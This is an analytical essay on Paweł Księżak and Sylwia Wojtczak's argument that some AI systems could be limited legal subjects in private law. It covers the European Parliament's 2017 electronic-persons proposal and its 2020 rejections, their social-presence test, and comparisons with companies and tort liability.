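# Paweł Księżak on whether AI can be a legal subject

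## Księżak's work and the European proposal for electronic persons

Paweł Księżak is a Polish scholar of civil law, which covers contracts, property, inheritance and compensation for harm. With the legal theorist Sylwia Wojtczak, he has argued that private law should treat some AI systems as legal subjects, meaning entities that can have rights or duties. Under their proposal, an AI would have this status only for the tasks listed for it in a register, and it would gain no right of its own to exist.

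Księżak and Wojtczak both worked at the University of Łódź when they wrote their main work on the subject, Księżak in the Civil Law Department and Wojtczak in the Department of Legal Policy. According to the publisher's biographical note of 2023, Księżak had practised as a solicitor for many years and was by then a judge of Poland's Supreme Court. His research had dealt mainly with unjust enrichment, liability for damage, inheritance and "personal goods", the non-financial interests, such as reputation, that civil law protects. He also led a research project on the civil law of robotics and AI, funded by Poland's National Science Centre.

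In 2020 Księżak and Wojtczak published "AI versus robot" in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*, where they asked what a new European civil law should cover and settled on AI. Another joint article that year discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Księżak alone wrote a 2020 chapter on how AI concludes contracts and a 2021 article on AI and the constitution, "My, Naród?" ("We, the Nation?"). Księżak and Wojtczak set out their joint position most fully in *Toward a Conceptual Network for the Private Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They go through the basic concepts of private law, from will and consent to property, contract and liability, and ask how each would have to change if AI took part in legal dealings. Księżak's *Artificial Intelligence and the Dawn of Cyborg Law* (2024), which he wrote alone,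 is about private law and human augmentation.

The 2023 book's chapter on legal subjectivity rests mainly on an article that Wojtczak published in *AI & Society* in 2022. The account of what makes something a legal subject is therefore originally hers, although in the book it appears under Księżak's name too.

### Legal subjects and their capacities

Lawyers often distinguish a "legal subject" from a "legal person". In the Polish Civil Code, "legal person" refers only to certain companies and institutions, and human beings are "natural persons". Księżak and Wojtczak use "legal subject" and "legal person" interchangeably. For them, neither term implies anything about biology, a soul or moral worth. A company, for example, is a legal person without being alive.

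Being a legal subject involves two abilities, and someone can have the first without the second. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties. Capacity for juridical acts is the ability to make contracts and perform other juridical acts by one's own conduct. A juridical act is one that someone performs in order to produce legal effects, and it has those effects because the person intended them. A three-year-old who inherits a flat owns it and may owe money on it, so the child has legal capacity. But the child cannot sell the flat, so a parent or guardian has to do it in the child's name. A company has both capacities. Its directors sign contracts, and the law counts their signature as the company's own act. Whether an AI can be a legal subject is therefore at least two questions, whether it could own and owe things and whether it could bind itself by a contract, and a lawmaker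 might answer them differently.

Księżak and Wojtczak go further and treat legal subjectivity as a matter of degree. A lawmaker can add rights, responsibilities and powers separately, and can take most of them away again (human rights are the exception, on the prevailing view). They find this gradation in Polish civil law, whose scholars distinguish:

- natural persons, who are human beings
- legal persons in the code's narrow sense, meaning the State Treasury and the organisations to which specific provisions give legal personality
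- "defective" legal persons, organisations without legal personality to which a statute nonetheless gives legal capacity (a general partnership is the usual example)
- other entities with some rights, responsibilities or powers, among them animals, which a Polish act of 1997 classes as living beings and not as things, and which it entitles to respect, protection and care

The last entry stretches the idea a long way. A dog can't own property or owe money, and a critic could fairly say that protecting a creature differs from making it a legal subject. The partnership is the better precedent for AI, because the law gives partnerships some of the powers of a person without full legal personhood.

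This reasoning draws on the "bundle theory" of the legal theorist Visa Kurki, which Księżak and Wojtczak broadly accept. Kurki describes legal personhood as a cluster of separate but connected elements, mainly particular claims, responsibilities and competences. On this view, a lawmaker could give an AI one small part of the bundle, such as the power to conclude one type of contract, without being logically required to grant the rest.

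They also borrow from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that some legal statements seem to describe a fact but actually ascribe a status. A judge who says "guilty", for example, puts the defendant in a new legal position. For Księżak and Wojtczak, "it is a legal subject" is such a statement when a lawmaker or judge makes it, so nobody could settle the matter by inspecting a program's code. The statement still depends on social rules that people already accept, so on this view lawmakers cannot meaningfully confer the status on anything they like.

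Księżak and Wojtczak think much of the disagreement over AI comes from people using one word for different ideas. When something new appears, lawmakers can import a name for it or extend an old one. The Polish Civil Code adopted the English word "leasing" alongside *najem*, the traditional rental contract. The Criminal Code of 1997 extended the old offence of handling stolen goods to cover computer software. Importing names multiplies concepts until ordinary people can no longer follow the law. Extending old names leads people to talk past one another, and Księżak and Wojtczak count the debate on legal personality for AI among the best examples.

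### The resolution of 2017

That debate reached European politics with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. Parliament was using its power to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a draft law; the resolution was not itself a law. The text came from the Legal Affairs Committee, where Mady Delvaux was in charge of the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

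Members of Parliament started from the concern that the traditional rules on compensation might not identify anyone who had to pay when a robot made autonomous decisions. Those rules worked where someone could trace the robot's harmful act to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Members saw a similar gap in contract law, because designers were building machines to choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

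In point 59, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of possible solutions, the last of which, 59(f), was a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament added that electronic personality might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties. A robot that owes compensation needs legal capacity and some money. To deal with third parties on its own account, for instance by contract, it also needs a capacity for juridical acts.

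Beside this stood a set of more ordinary measures:

- A Union-wide register would cover advanced robots, where relevant and necessary for specific categories, and a new EU agency for robotics and AI might run it.
- Producers or owners of certain robots would have to take out insurance, as car owners do. Parliament noted one difference from motor insurance, which covers human acts and failures: cover for robots would have to take account of every potentially responsible party in the chain.
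- A compensation fund would pay where no insurance did. The Commission was to consider whether one fund should serve all smart autonomous robots or each category should have its own, and whether contributors should pay once or periodically.
- Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund, or who jointly took out insurance, could have their own liability limited.
- An individual registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who had contributed and how far the fund's liability for property damage went.

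None of these measures requires a robot to be a person. Cars have compulsory insurance and registration numbers without being legal subjects. In point 56, Parliament also noted that, at least for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The electronic person was one distant option among several, but much of the later argument treated it as more than that.

The resolution was narrower than its reputation suggests. Parliament described a "smart robot" as one that gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least minor physical support and is not alive in the biological sense. Learning from experience was optional. A program that buys and sells over the internet fits this description badly, although it raises the contract problem as much as any robot does. In "AI versus robot", Księżak and Wojtczak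 concluded that future legislation should address AI, whether or not it has a body, and pointed out that the EU institutions moved from "robots" to "AI systems" after 2017.

### The refusals of 2020

The proposal for electronic persons faced opposition from the beginning. *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*, an Out-Law News article, covered the 2017 vote and an earlier study for the Legal Affairs Committee that had advised against the idea. Much of the later opposition came from people who feared that manufacturers would escape liability. The European Parliament rejected the idea on 20 October 2020 in two resolutions that gave different reasons.

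The first, the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), dealt with harm. Members accepted that the opacity and autonomy of AI systems could make it very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harmful act to a particular human decision. But they concluded, contrary to what 59(f) had suggested, that legal personality for the AI is "not necessary", because harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone "building, deploying or interfering with the systems", and the law can make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable. They put it more strongly in the draft regulation annexed to the resolution, where they wrote that any change in the law should start by making clear that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

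The European Parliament wanted to hold the operator responsible instead of the robot. Operators of high-risk systems would be liable even without fault and would have to carry insurance. For other systems, the law would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved due care. Parliament thus kept compulsory insurance from 2017, but it now opposed a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in that insurance.

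The European Parliament refused legal personality for AI a second time in its 2020 resolution *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies*, which passed by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. Members held that such personality could weaken human creators' motivation, and that only natural or legal persons who had lawfully created a work should receive rights in it. CDSL, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, counted a third refusal in a companion resolution. In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, it called all three a mistake, arguing that Parliament's own diagnosis of the problems pointed toward embracing change.

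These are policy reasons, and they leave part of the 2017 question open. If an injured person can always sue an insured operator, one reason for creating electronic persons disappears. But the ability to sue does not explain how a contract is formed when software has chosen the other party and settled the terms, which was the second gap members saw in 2017. Much of the interest in Księżak and Wojtczak's case for a limited status comes from that gap.

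EU legislation has since followed the 2020 approach. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two liability directives, one based on fault and one on defective products. Księżak and Wojtczak judged that these only partly met Parliament's 2017 request. The Commission later withdrew the fault-based proposal. The other became the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers and other businesses liable for its defects. The AI Act, also from 2024, places duties on the people and organisations that supply or use AI systems, and neither law makes an AI system a legal person.

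### The scope of the 2023 book

Księżak and Wojtczak thus published their book after Parliament had rejected its central idea, and they disagree with Parliament about method as well as result. In the liability resolution, Parliament saw no need to completely revise rules that worked well. Księżak and Wojtczak cite the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who observed that textbooks hide scientific revolutions by presenting them as additions to existing knowledge. They argue that lawyers do the same, valuing stability so highly that they fit new things into old concepts to keep up an appearance of continuity. They acknowledge that Kuhn was describing how science behaves, not prescribing anything. The analogy therefore cannot show that private law needs new concepts, which has to be shown from particular cases.

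The cases come from private law, mainly the Roman-based law of continental Europe. The authors do not tie their proposals to any one country and often work with model rules, such as the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a code that scholars wrote for European private law. They discuss constitutional, criminal and administrative law only where it directly affects private law. They assume that the state is a liberal democracy and that administrative law will classify, certify and register AI systems. Their proposal relies heavily on this second assumption.

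They describe the book as "a little futuristic" and generally reject objections of the form "this is not possible". But they consider only narrow AI, including narrow AI stronger than what existed at the time, and exclude superintelligence because they think nobody can predict what would happen then. They finished writing in late 2022, just before chatbots built for no single task came into wide use. Such systems fit neither category well, which matters for a proposal that ties an AI's legal powers to a registered purpose.

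In the chapter on subjectivity, they also say they will discuss only who or what the law has in practice counted as a legal subject and what this allows us to predict about AI, not who or what deserves to be one. This limit is hard to keep, because the same chapter has a section on whether AI *should* receive the status, and any proposal for a register is a proposal about what the law ought to be.

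## The test for being a legal subject: a place in social life

In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity* (2023), the second chapter of their book, Księżak and Wojtczak look for what legal subjects have in common. In their view, being a legal subject depends on whether an entity has a place in social life and whether people value it there. They reject the usual criteria of sentience (the ability to feel) and reason.

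### The ladder of animals, AI, companies and humans

Writers who ask whether AI could be a legal subject usually compare it with animals or companies. Księżak and Wojtczak think both comparisons assume a single ranking of entities by their likeness to humans. In this ranking, animals are at the bottom because they feel but, on the traditional view, do not reason. Present-day AI comes next, with imperfect reason and no feeling. Companies and other collective bodies are higher because they have the combined reason of the people in them. Humans are at the top because they have both reason and feeling. An entity's rank then determines how many rights it gets.

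This way of thinking affects arguments about AI authorship. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a US appeals court rejected a copyright claim brought in the name of a macaque that had photographed itself, and some lawyers have used such animal cases to argue that an AI cannot be an author. Księżak and Wojtczak reply that these cases are a poor guide to AI, because animals have social lives and values of their own and are not weaker copies of humans, whereas people build AI to imitate or outdo human abilities. The ladder also implies that an AI with feelings and full reason would have to rank beside humans.

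### Zombies, rivers and the limits of observation

Księżak and Wojtczak argue against the ladder using a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers's "zombie" is identical to a human being down to the last molecule and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Chalmers claimed only that such a creature is logically possible. Księżak and Wojtczak ask how the law should treat one. Its body, genes, brain activity and behaviour would all be human, and nobody except its maker, if it had one, would know that it felt nothing, so the law would have to treat it as a person. They then ask how a zombie differs from a robot that copies human behaviour perfectly, and find that only the material differs.

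They rely on another philosopher, Robert Kirk, to answer the obvious objections. Kirk argues that some program might give a machine human-like abilities, even if computers only do what their programs make them do. To the objection that computers are made of the wrong stuff, he replies that few people would refuse to recognise an intelligent extraterrestrial because of its tissues. He sees no good argument that intelligence or consciousness needs free will, and he asks what a soul would contribute to thinking.

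Księżak and Wojtczak conclude that the law would have to accept a robot that is exactly like a zombie, and that a robot only partly like one should receive subjectivity in proportion to the likeness. The second conclusion brings back the ladder, but they reach it only by assuming, for the sake of argument, that likeness to humans is what matters. The thought experiment therefore does not directly support their own test. At most, it supports the narrower claim that the law should not make a status depend on something nobody can check.

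Księżak and Wojtczak argue that people know consciousness only from their own case and judge everyone else's by analogy. Psychiatrists sometimes disagree about whether a defendant is sane. If experts can't settle such questions about humans, Księżak and Wojtczak doubt that anyone could settle them about animals or machines.

Existing law does not fit the two criteria well. Newborn babies and people in a coma are full legal subjects. Psychopaths are criminally responsible even though they lack empathy or remorse, and companies are legal subjects even though they feel nothing. New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui river as a legal subject, and an Indian court did the same for the Ganges and the Yamuna, although India's Supreme Court soon suspended that ruling.

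The rivers are the weakest of these examples. Księżak and Wojtczak mention in a footnote that Māori culture regards certain rivers as sentient and endowed with reason. If New Zealand's lawmakers were acting on that belief, the case shows that people disagree about what is sentient, not that they can do without sentience as a criterion. The coma patient is a better example, though a defender of the ladder could say that the law protects all members of a species whose members normally feel and reason. Księżak and Wojtczak accept that being human is enough for legal subjectivity, but they find this answer unhelpful because it leads to endless disputes about when a human being begins and how much of a body can be replaced by machinery.

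### Presence and value

Księżak and Wojtczak base their own test on the idea that law exists only between people. They cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a right hand that gives money to the left. The right hand can write a deed of gift and the left a receipt, but none of the usual consequences of a gift follow. They argue that if law is social in this sense, its subjects are whatever takes part in social life.

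A person can take part in social life without doing anything. A man in a coma is still somebody's son, brother and husband. If his family stopped counting him as present, his wife would no longer be his brother's sister-in-law. Księżak and Wojtczak count him as present because the network of relationships would be different without him.

People must also value the entity, either for its own sake (intrinsic value) or for what it does for them (instrumental value). That value has to affect how people relate to the entity or to one another. A great painting has intrinsic value, but Księżak and Wojtczak think it does not change the character of social relationships, so it isn't a candidate for being a legal subject.

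Something therefore counts as a legal subject "only when" it takes part or is present in social life and people value it there. This wording makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient. Księżak and Wojtczak insist that social standing comes first and legal status follows from it. They expect legal status to follow naturally when people value a participant for its own sake. If its value is only instrumental, the amount and quality of that value decide whether society should grant it any legal status. AI falls into this second, less certain group.

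The authors use ancient Rome to illustrate both kinds of value. Citizens and slaves both took part in social life, but Romans valued citizens intrinsically and slaves instrumentally. On the authors' reading, both were legal subjects, with very different rights. Roman law also let owners buy and sell slaves as property, so the example shows that a legal subject might have very few rights.

An unborn child's place in social life is still forming. Under a rule that many legal systems took from Roman law, an unborn child counts as already born whenever its own interests are at stake. A child whose father dies during the pregnancy can therefore inherit, provided it is born alive. Księżak and Wojtczak explain this condition by saying that the child becomes a legal subject only if it goes on to join social life. They say nobody would make a legal subject of an embryo miscarried in the first trimester,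 because it never had a social role outside "very private or idiosyncratic mental attitudes". Many bereaved parents would object to that description. It also implies that one person's attachment to an AI is not enough to give it a place in social life.

Kurki's bundle theory fits the test better than Hart's theory does, because it allows Księżak and Wojtczak to say that a minor or specialised social role justifies only a few elements of legal personhood. Hart held that people ascribe legal status, and he called such concepts "defeasible", meaning that people define them through exceptions rather than a fixed set of conditions. That suits a status which lawmakers extend case by case, but it fits poorly with Księżak and Wojtczak's claim to have found a "true criterion" of subjectivity. Hart later gave up the main claims of the 1949 essay they quote.

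### Why influence matters more than autonomy

Księżak and Wojtczak apply the test to AI and predict that it will soon take part in social life "even if it is not at the moment". They think autonomy is the wrong thing to look at, although much of the European debate had been about autonomous robots. A fully self-driving car, without special functions, is just a means of travel. A chatbot under human supervision is less autonomous, but it may persuade someone to sign a contract, or talk them into or out of suicide. It may also sway a court, and American judges already use software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Because such a system communicates in language that people understand and can change their decisions and even their personalities, Księżak and Wojtczak say it has "a role" more than "a function".

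The idea is plausible as an account of social presence, but it fits poorly with the legal problem that led to the debate. A program that chooses a supplier and agrees a price may need some legal power to conclude the contract because it acts without a human, whether or not anyone is fond of it or takes its advice. A companion chatbot can greatly influence a lonely person without needing to make a contract. Such influence is at least as good a reason to restrict a system as to give it legal powers.

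Księżak and Wojtczak infer that people in Western societies give AI at least instrumental social value. They point to its use as company for old people and as therapy for autistic children, and observe that talking to an AI has become acceptable, while an adult who confides in a teddy bear worries the neighbours. In the distant future, users might value an AI for its own sake, as they do their pets, if it became conscious or imitated consciousness well enough.

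### Evidence since 2023

The authors' examples were mostly robots, among them Sony's dog AIBO, SoftBank's Pepper and the University of Hertfordshire's Kaspar. The use of chatbots has since provided far better evidence that AI has a place in social life. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, as Gault reported for 404 Media in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of this group consider the AI a friend.

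These numbers confirm that many people treat AI socially, but the quality of the relationship is less clear. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, as Gault noted, but only 12% of young Poles did, and in most countries the most common rating was middling. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

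An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

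This is close to the paper's test for the man in a coma, since the network of relationships did change when the AI was gone. It supports the paper's claim that AI can have a social role even when nobody regards it as a friend. But AI had this effect by taking the place of human contact, which is an odd reason to count it as a participant that people are supposed to value.

Public opinion on that point is much less favourable than the paper's claim that people "clearly do not feel anxious" about admitting AI to social life suggests. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the previous week, and that 69% thought AI would weaken the bonds between people. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Yam (2026) reported that more of the 3,488 American adults surveyed by the Pew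 Research Center in June 2026 thought chatbots hurt than helped the people who turn to them for social and mental health support. People can find a tool useful for themselves and still think it bad for society. The forecast that AI would be present in social life has come true, at least in the countries surveyed, but the evidence that society values it as a participant is mixed.

### From what the law does to what it should do

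Księżak and Wojtczak promise only to describe, but they conclude that AI "should be endowed with legal subjectivity" because it is, or soon will be, part of social life. Even if their forecast is correct, a pattern in past law cannot by itself establish that conclusion. They are aware of this problem and say in a footnote that they do not derive duties from social facts.

The conclusion is better read as a claim that AI is useful enough in certain roles to justify a few legal powers than as another forecast. On this reading, the social test only makes AI a candidate for legal subjectivity, and the case for granting it depends on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They call some form of subjectivity for AI "inescapable", but they also argue, drawing on Hart, that lawmakers confer this status. Lawmakers can therefore refuse it, as the European Parliament did three years before the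 book appeared. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers both instrumental reasons for AI personhood, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, and inherent ones, such as moral worth and autonomy, and finds neither kind sufficient yet.

Treating the test as more than a first filter would also admit too much. Smartphones and television have changed how people spend time together, and people value them. By the standard applied to the coma patient, they are present in social life. Księżak and Wojtczak could answer that a phone has a function rather than a role, but that distinction is hard to draw once a chatbot runs on the phone. They could also say that presence and value are only necessary conditions. That would let them exclude the phone, but they would then need something else to explain why the chatbot qualifies.

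The test would be dangerous as a moral standard because it makes a person's legal position depend on how other people regard them. Księżak and Wojtczak observe that in societies which accepted the killing of newborns, the dead children did not count as heirs and had no place in the family tree. The test may describe those societies correctly, but nobody should want it as a rule, and Księżak and Wojtczak don't propose it as one. They treat human rights as something a lawmaker cannot take away, so for humans they fall back on a protection that does not depend on social value.

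### A reply from defenders of sentience

Courts use indirect evidence every day to decide what a defendant intended or how much pain an accident caused, which gives those who think sentience matters a good answer to the objection that nobody can observe it. In *Against Dignity*, the Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski similarly prefers that lawmakers base animals' legal position on scientific evidence about sentience, nervous systems and the needs typical of each species. He and Andrzej Elżanowski proposed legal rights for vertebrates in *Animals as Non-personal Carriers*, and possibly for other animals if science recognises their subjectivity.

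This also weakens the zombie argument. A zombie and a chatbot that writes about pain look alike only if behaviour is the sole evidence. The zombie has a human brain, which would give an observer strong but misleading evidence that it felt pain. The chatbot has no such brain, and it learned to write from texts by people who do feel.

In *Human, not too Human*, Pietrzykowski outlines a status for sentient animals and some other entities that carries a single right, the right to have their vital interests weighed against other considerations. An AI without feelings has no such interests. Księżak and Wojtczak use the bundle theory to argue for AI as a legal subject, but Kurki's view of claim-rights, which are rights that other people have a duty to respect, also counts against it. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of the 2019 book that Księżak and Wojtczak cite,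 Kurki approaches claim-rights partly by asking whether an AI could be of "ultimate value", a much higher standard than being useful in social life. He explains that some human groups can hold such rights because the groups are a shared project of human beings.

The reply succeeds against any proposal to protect an AI for its own sake. It is weak against a proposal to give an AI a narrow power to make contracts, since such a power need not serve the AI's interests. Księżak and Wojtczak want only limited powers for AI, so they could accept most of what Pietrzykowski says about sentience and keep their proposal, but they would have to give up the claim that a single test explains the standing of babies, pets and trading software.

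### Księżak's book of 2024

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dawn of Cyborg Law*, Księżak turns to people who combine their minds with machines but keeps the core of the joint theory. He again describes subjectivity as a bundle of rights, duties and capacities that comes from taking part in social life. He also says again that some types of AI may have a "punctual and contextual" form of it, limited to the fields where their social role justifies it. He adds that in contractual relations an AI may be treated as a proxy with legal capacity for that purpose alone.

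Księżak is more restrictive about the purpose of the status. AI would have only "residual" subjectivity with a "subservient" function, and the aim would be to secure human power over even the most advanced machines. In 2023 he and Wojtczak had left open a distant future in which people valued AI for its own sake, but in 2024 Księżak rules out an equal partnership for the foreseeable future, meaning the time before a technological "singularity".

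The larger change is to the boundary of the human subject, which Księżak argues can no longer sensibly be the skin. A chip in a watch can do the same work as a chip under the skin, and the law already protects some things outside the body, such as a person's name and image, as part of the person. He concludes that a device closely tied to someone's mind can become part of that human subject, even if it is outside the body. The smartphone, which was a problem for the social test, might then be protected as an extension of its owner without becoming a subject itself.

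This gives AI two possible positions that are hard to combine, as a person's proxy and as part of that person. Księżak imagines two farmers haggling over a chicken while AI systems in their heads decide what each will say. The farmers are then only messengers, and the contract binds whoever the law holds answerable for the algorithms. But a proxy has to be separate from the person it acts for, and an AI that is part of the farmer is not. Księżak calls the result "symbiotic" subjectivity. He says it could be described as either a human acting with a machine's help or a machine with residual legal capacity acting with a human's help, and admits that the law lacks the tools for it. For practical purposes, he would hold the person who uses the technology liable, with exceptions, and would create a special category of "assisted" declarations of intent, with extra protection for the other party.

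He also extends graded subjectivity to humans. People with different enhancements would have different rights and duties, and others might need to check a person's digital "nameplate" before making a contract. Księżak insists that everyone would have the same basic human rights and that no type of human would rank above another. But mental abilities would again help determine what a person may legally do, which is uncomfortably close to the ladder that he and Wojtczak had rejected a year earlier.

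## How far an AI resembles a company

Companies are the obvious precedent for making an AI a legal subject, and Księżak and Wojtczak use it selectively. They think an AI resembles a company because it is artificial and useful and has no claim to exist, but differs in how it reaches decisions and causes harm.

### What the two have in common

Neither a company nor an AI system feels anything, and people value both mainly for their usefulness. A company's owners, founders or members can wind it up, and nobody thinks this wrongs the company. Courts sometimes keep an organisation going because it is useful to people. A German court can appoint missing board members to an association in urgent cases, and a Polish court can appoint a curator for a legal person that has no working management, though the curator may end up liquidating it.

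By the same reasoning, Księżak and Wojtczak would let an AI's owner switch it off or delete its code, even if the AI held assets and had made contracts. The main exception would protect human beings, such as a patient who depends on the system. They accept that the law would need rules for the unfinished affairs and remaining assets of an AI its owner had shut down.

### A legal person without people

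A company usually has people in it, and an AI does not. Księżak and Wojtczak reply that a legal person does not logically need human members. Some foundations exist for the benefit of other legal persons or of projects, and some partnerships consist entirely of companies.

They also imagine a legal person that nobody runs. Its founder writes a standing order into the founding document, or codes it as a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out its terms automatically. The order pays a sum to a named recipient once a year from the entity's bank account or cryptocurrency wallet until the money runs out. They admit that such an entity would be very impractical and is therefore not legally possible, but they expect some organisations to hand their management over to AI in future.

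The example shows that an entity could have legal capacity, meaning that it could own money and owe payments, without any human making decisions for it while it operates. It does not show that the entity could make contracts by its own conduct, because the founder made every decision in advance. An AI that picks a supplier and agrees a price makes decisions itself, which the imagined foundation never does. A critic could also accept that a legal person doesn't need members but insist that it needs a human who set it up and is responsible for it.

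### Whose decision counts

Księżak and Wojtczak themselves stress the role of the humans inside a company when they discuss contracts. If a company's president signs a contract while mentally incapable or on the basis of false information, a court may be able to set it aside, because the relevant will is that of the people acting for the company. An autonomous AI makes the decision itself, so only circumstances relating to the AI could justify invalidating the contract.

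They make the same distinction about freedom of speech, which some legal systems extend to companies. They argue that a company's statements express what people have thought, whereas an AI's do not. They also fear that businesses would use an AI's supposed freedom of speech as an excuse. Microsoft, for example, might have defended the racist output of its chatbot Tay that way instead of apologising for it.

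In these arguments, human minds are essential to whether a company's contract is valid or its speech deserves protection, yet in the example of the foundation that nobody runs, a legal person can exist without humans. The two positions are in tension but compatible, since an entity might exist without humans even though humans make the decisions in every actual company. But the company is then a good precedent for giving an AI some legal status and a poor one for letting it make contracts, which is the power the proposal most needs.

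Companies do offer one useful precedent for contracts. Courts ask whether a person had enough "discernment", or understanding, to make a contract, but the law assumes that any company that has met the formal requirements has it. Księżak and Wojtczak would likewise have officials screen AI systems in advance, through certification and registration. They also compare the demand for explainable AI with the minutes of board meetings, which let outsiders see how a company reached a decision.

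### Why harm makes an AI look more human

Księżak and Wojtczak consider an AI closer to a human being than to a company in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm outside contracts. An AI's many parts form a whole that operates much like an organism, whether or not it has a body. If an AI causes damage, Księżak and Wojtczak regard the AI itself as the wrongdoer, not its components or helpers. An AI in a robot can also move objects, while a company needs people or tools to do anything physical.

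This describes an AI's behavior better than the sources of its failures. A self-driving car brakes as a single unit, but one firm's sensor or another firm's training data may cause a crash. Księżak and Wojtczak also agree with the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner that the law handles some algorithmic harms badly, including those caused by networks of connected computers and by work in which human and machine contributions are inseparable. In those cases it is hard to find one organism to blame.

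### Would the makers escape liability?

The main objection to legal personality for AI is that it would protect the people who build and use it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, made this objection three months after Parliament's resolution of February 2017. It opposed any legal status for robots or AI because of an "unacceptable risk of moral hazard", meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the cost. Manufacturers are careful partly because they have to pay for harm, and the committee feared they would lose this incentive if liability passed to the robot. It also rejected the comparison with limited companies because, it argued, a natural person is always ultimately responsible for a company.

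In April 2018, 285 politicians, researchers, industry leaders and other experts raised similar objections in an open letter to the European Commission. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt warned in 2019 that those who develop and employ AI must not be able to "outsource and escape responsibility" in this way.

The committee was too generous to companies. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so when a company goes bankrupt, the people it harmed may get nothing, even if every director obeyed the law. Lawmakers accept this because limited liability encourages investment. The precedent therefore supports both sides, because it shows that the legal system can function despite the risk the committee described and that the risk is real.

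Księżak and Wojtczak think lawmakers could control it with familiar tools:

- The AI would have assets of its own, as a limited liability partnership does, and the people who benefit from its work would supply them.
- Insurance would be compulsory, and the premium would depend on how often the AI failed.
- Victims would have one defendant, the AI, and would not have to work out the shares of its producer, user, trainer and data provider.
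- Lawmakers could also make whoever has to maintain the AI liable for its failures.

The assets matter because an AI without property could compensate a victim only with itself. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, whom they quote, points out that this would be little help to a victim who wants money.

Assets and insurance can compensate victims fairly well, up to the sum available, but they do less to keep people careful. A premium that rises with the failure rate encourages safety only if whoever pays it can make the AI safer. If the manufacturer or owner pays, the incentive remains, but the AI is then just a means of passing human money to the victim. Księżak and Wojtczak would probably accept this, since they describe an AI's property as a function of human ownership. Their replies answer much of the objection, but they do so by relying again on the humans behind the AI.

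Making the maintainer liable does this openly, but if the AI's fund were too small, the victim would have to sue the maintainer as well and would lose the advantage of a single defendant. The best way to combine maintainer liability with a single defendant would be for the insurer to pay first and then recover the money from the business responsible. That would spare the victim a complicated dispute, though the businesses would still have to resolve it among themselves. The fund would also need protection against an owner who shut down the AI once claims began to arrive, just as company law stops shareholders from taking a company's remaining assets before its creditors are paid.

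If the only aim is compensation, legal personality adds little, because lawmakers could get most of these benefits by making the operator liable and requiring insurance, as Parliament proposed for high-risk systems in 2020.

Księżak and Wojtczak would release some humans from liability. A user who carefully chose a certified AI, followed the manufacturer's instructions and installed the updates would not be at fault if it malfunctioned. They think it irrational to make a less reliable human check a more reliable machine, for example when an AI reads an X-ray as showing disease and the radiologist sees nothing. That may be fair to the radiologist, but it is close to what Hildebrandt warned about. It is acceptable only if the patient can get compensation from somebody else, so the fund and the insurance would have to exist before users received this protection.

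### How an AI could be at fault

Księżak and Wojtczak expect that in most cases where the AI itself was liable, the liability would be strict, so the victim would not have to prove fault. But they think strict liability for the people behind an AI can be unfair. Suppose a surgical robot is more accurate than a surgeon. If the hospital is strictly liable for the robot but liable for the surgeon only when the surgeon was at fault, the law penalises the safer choice. They also see no justification for strict liability when one delivery robot destroys another, since both work under the same technical and legal standards. Without strict liability, a court would need some way to decide whether an AI was at fault, even though an AI has no state of mind to examine.

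They return to companies with an example in which three directors vote on whether to strengthen a building. The motion needs an absolute majority, and it fails because one director votes for it, one votes against and one abstains. The building collapses and a court finds the company at fault. Only one director voted against the work, so the outcome depended on the voting rules as well as on what the directors wanted. From this they tentatively suggest that fault belongs to "physical-social systems", in which they include companies, humans and AI. They also cite the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who argues that responsibility is a contract between people and has no location in the brain.

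The example shows that corporate fault is more than the sum of individual guilt, but it still involves directors who could each understand the danger and could have voted differently. When an AI behaves badly, there may be nobody inside it or near it who could have understood the danger and acted differently.

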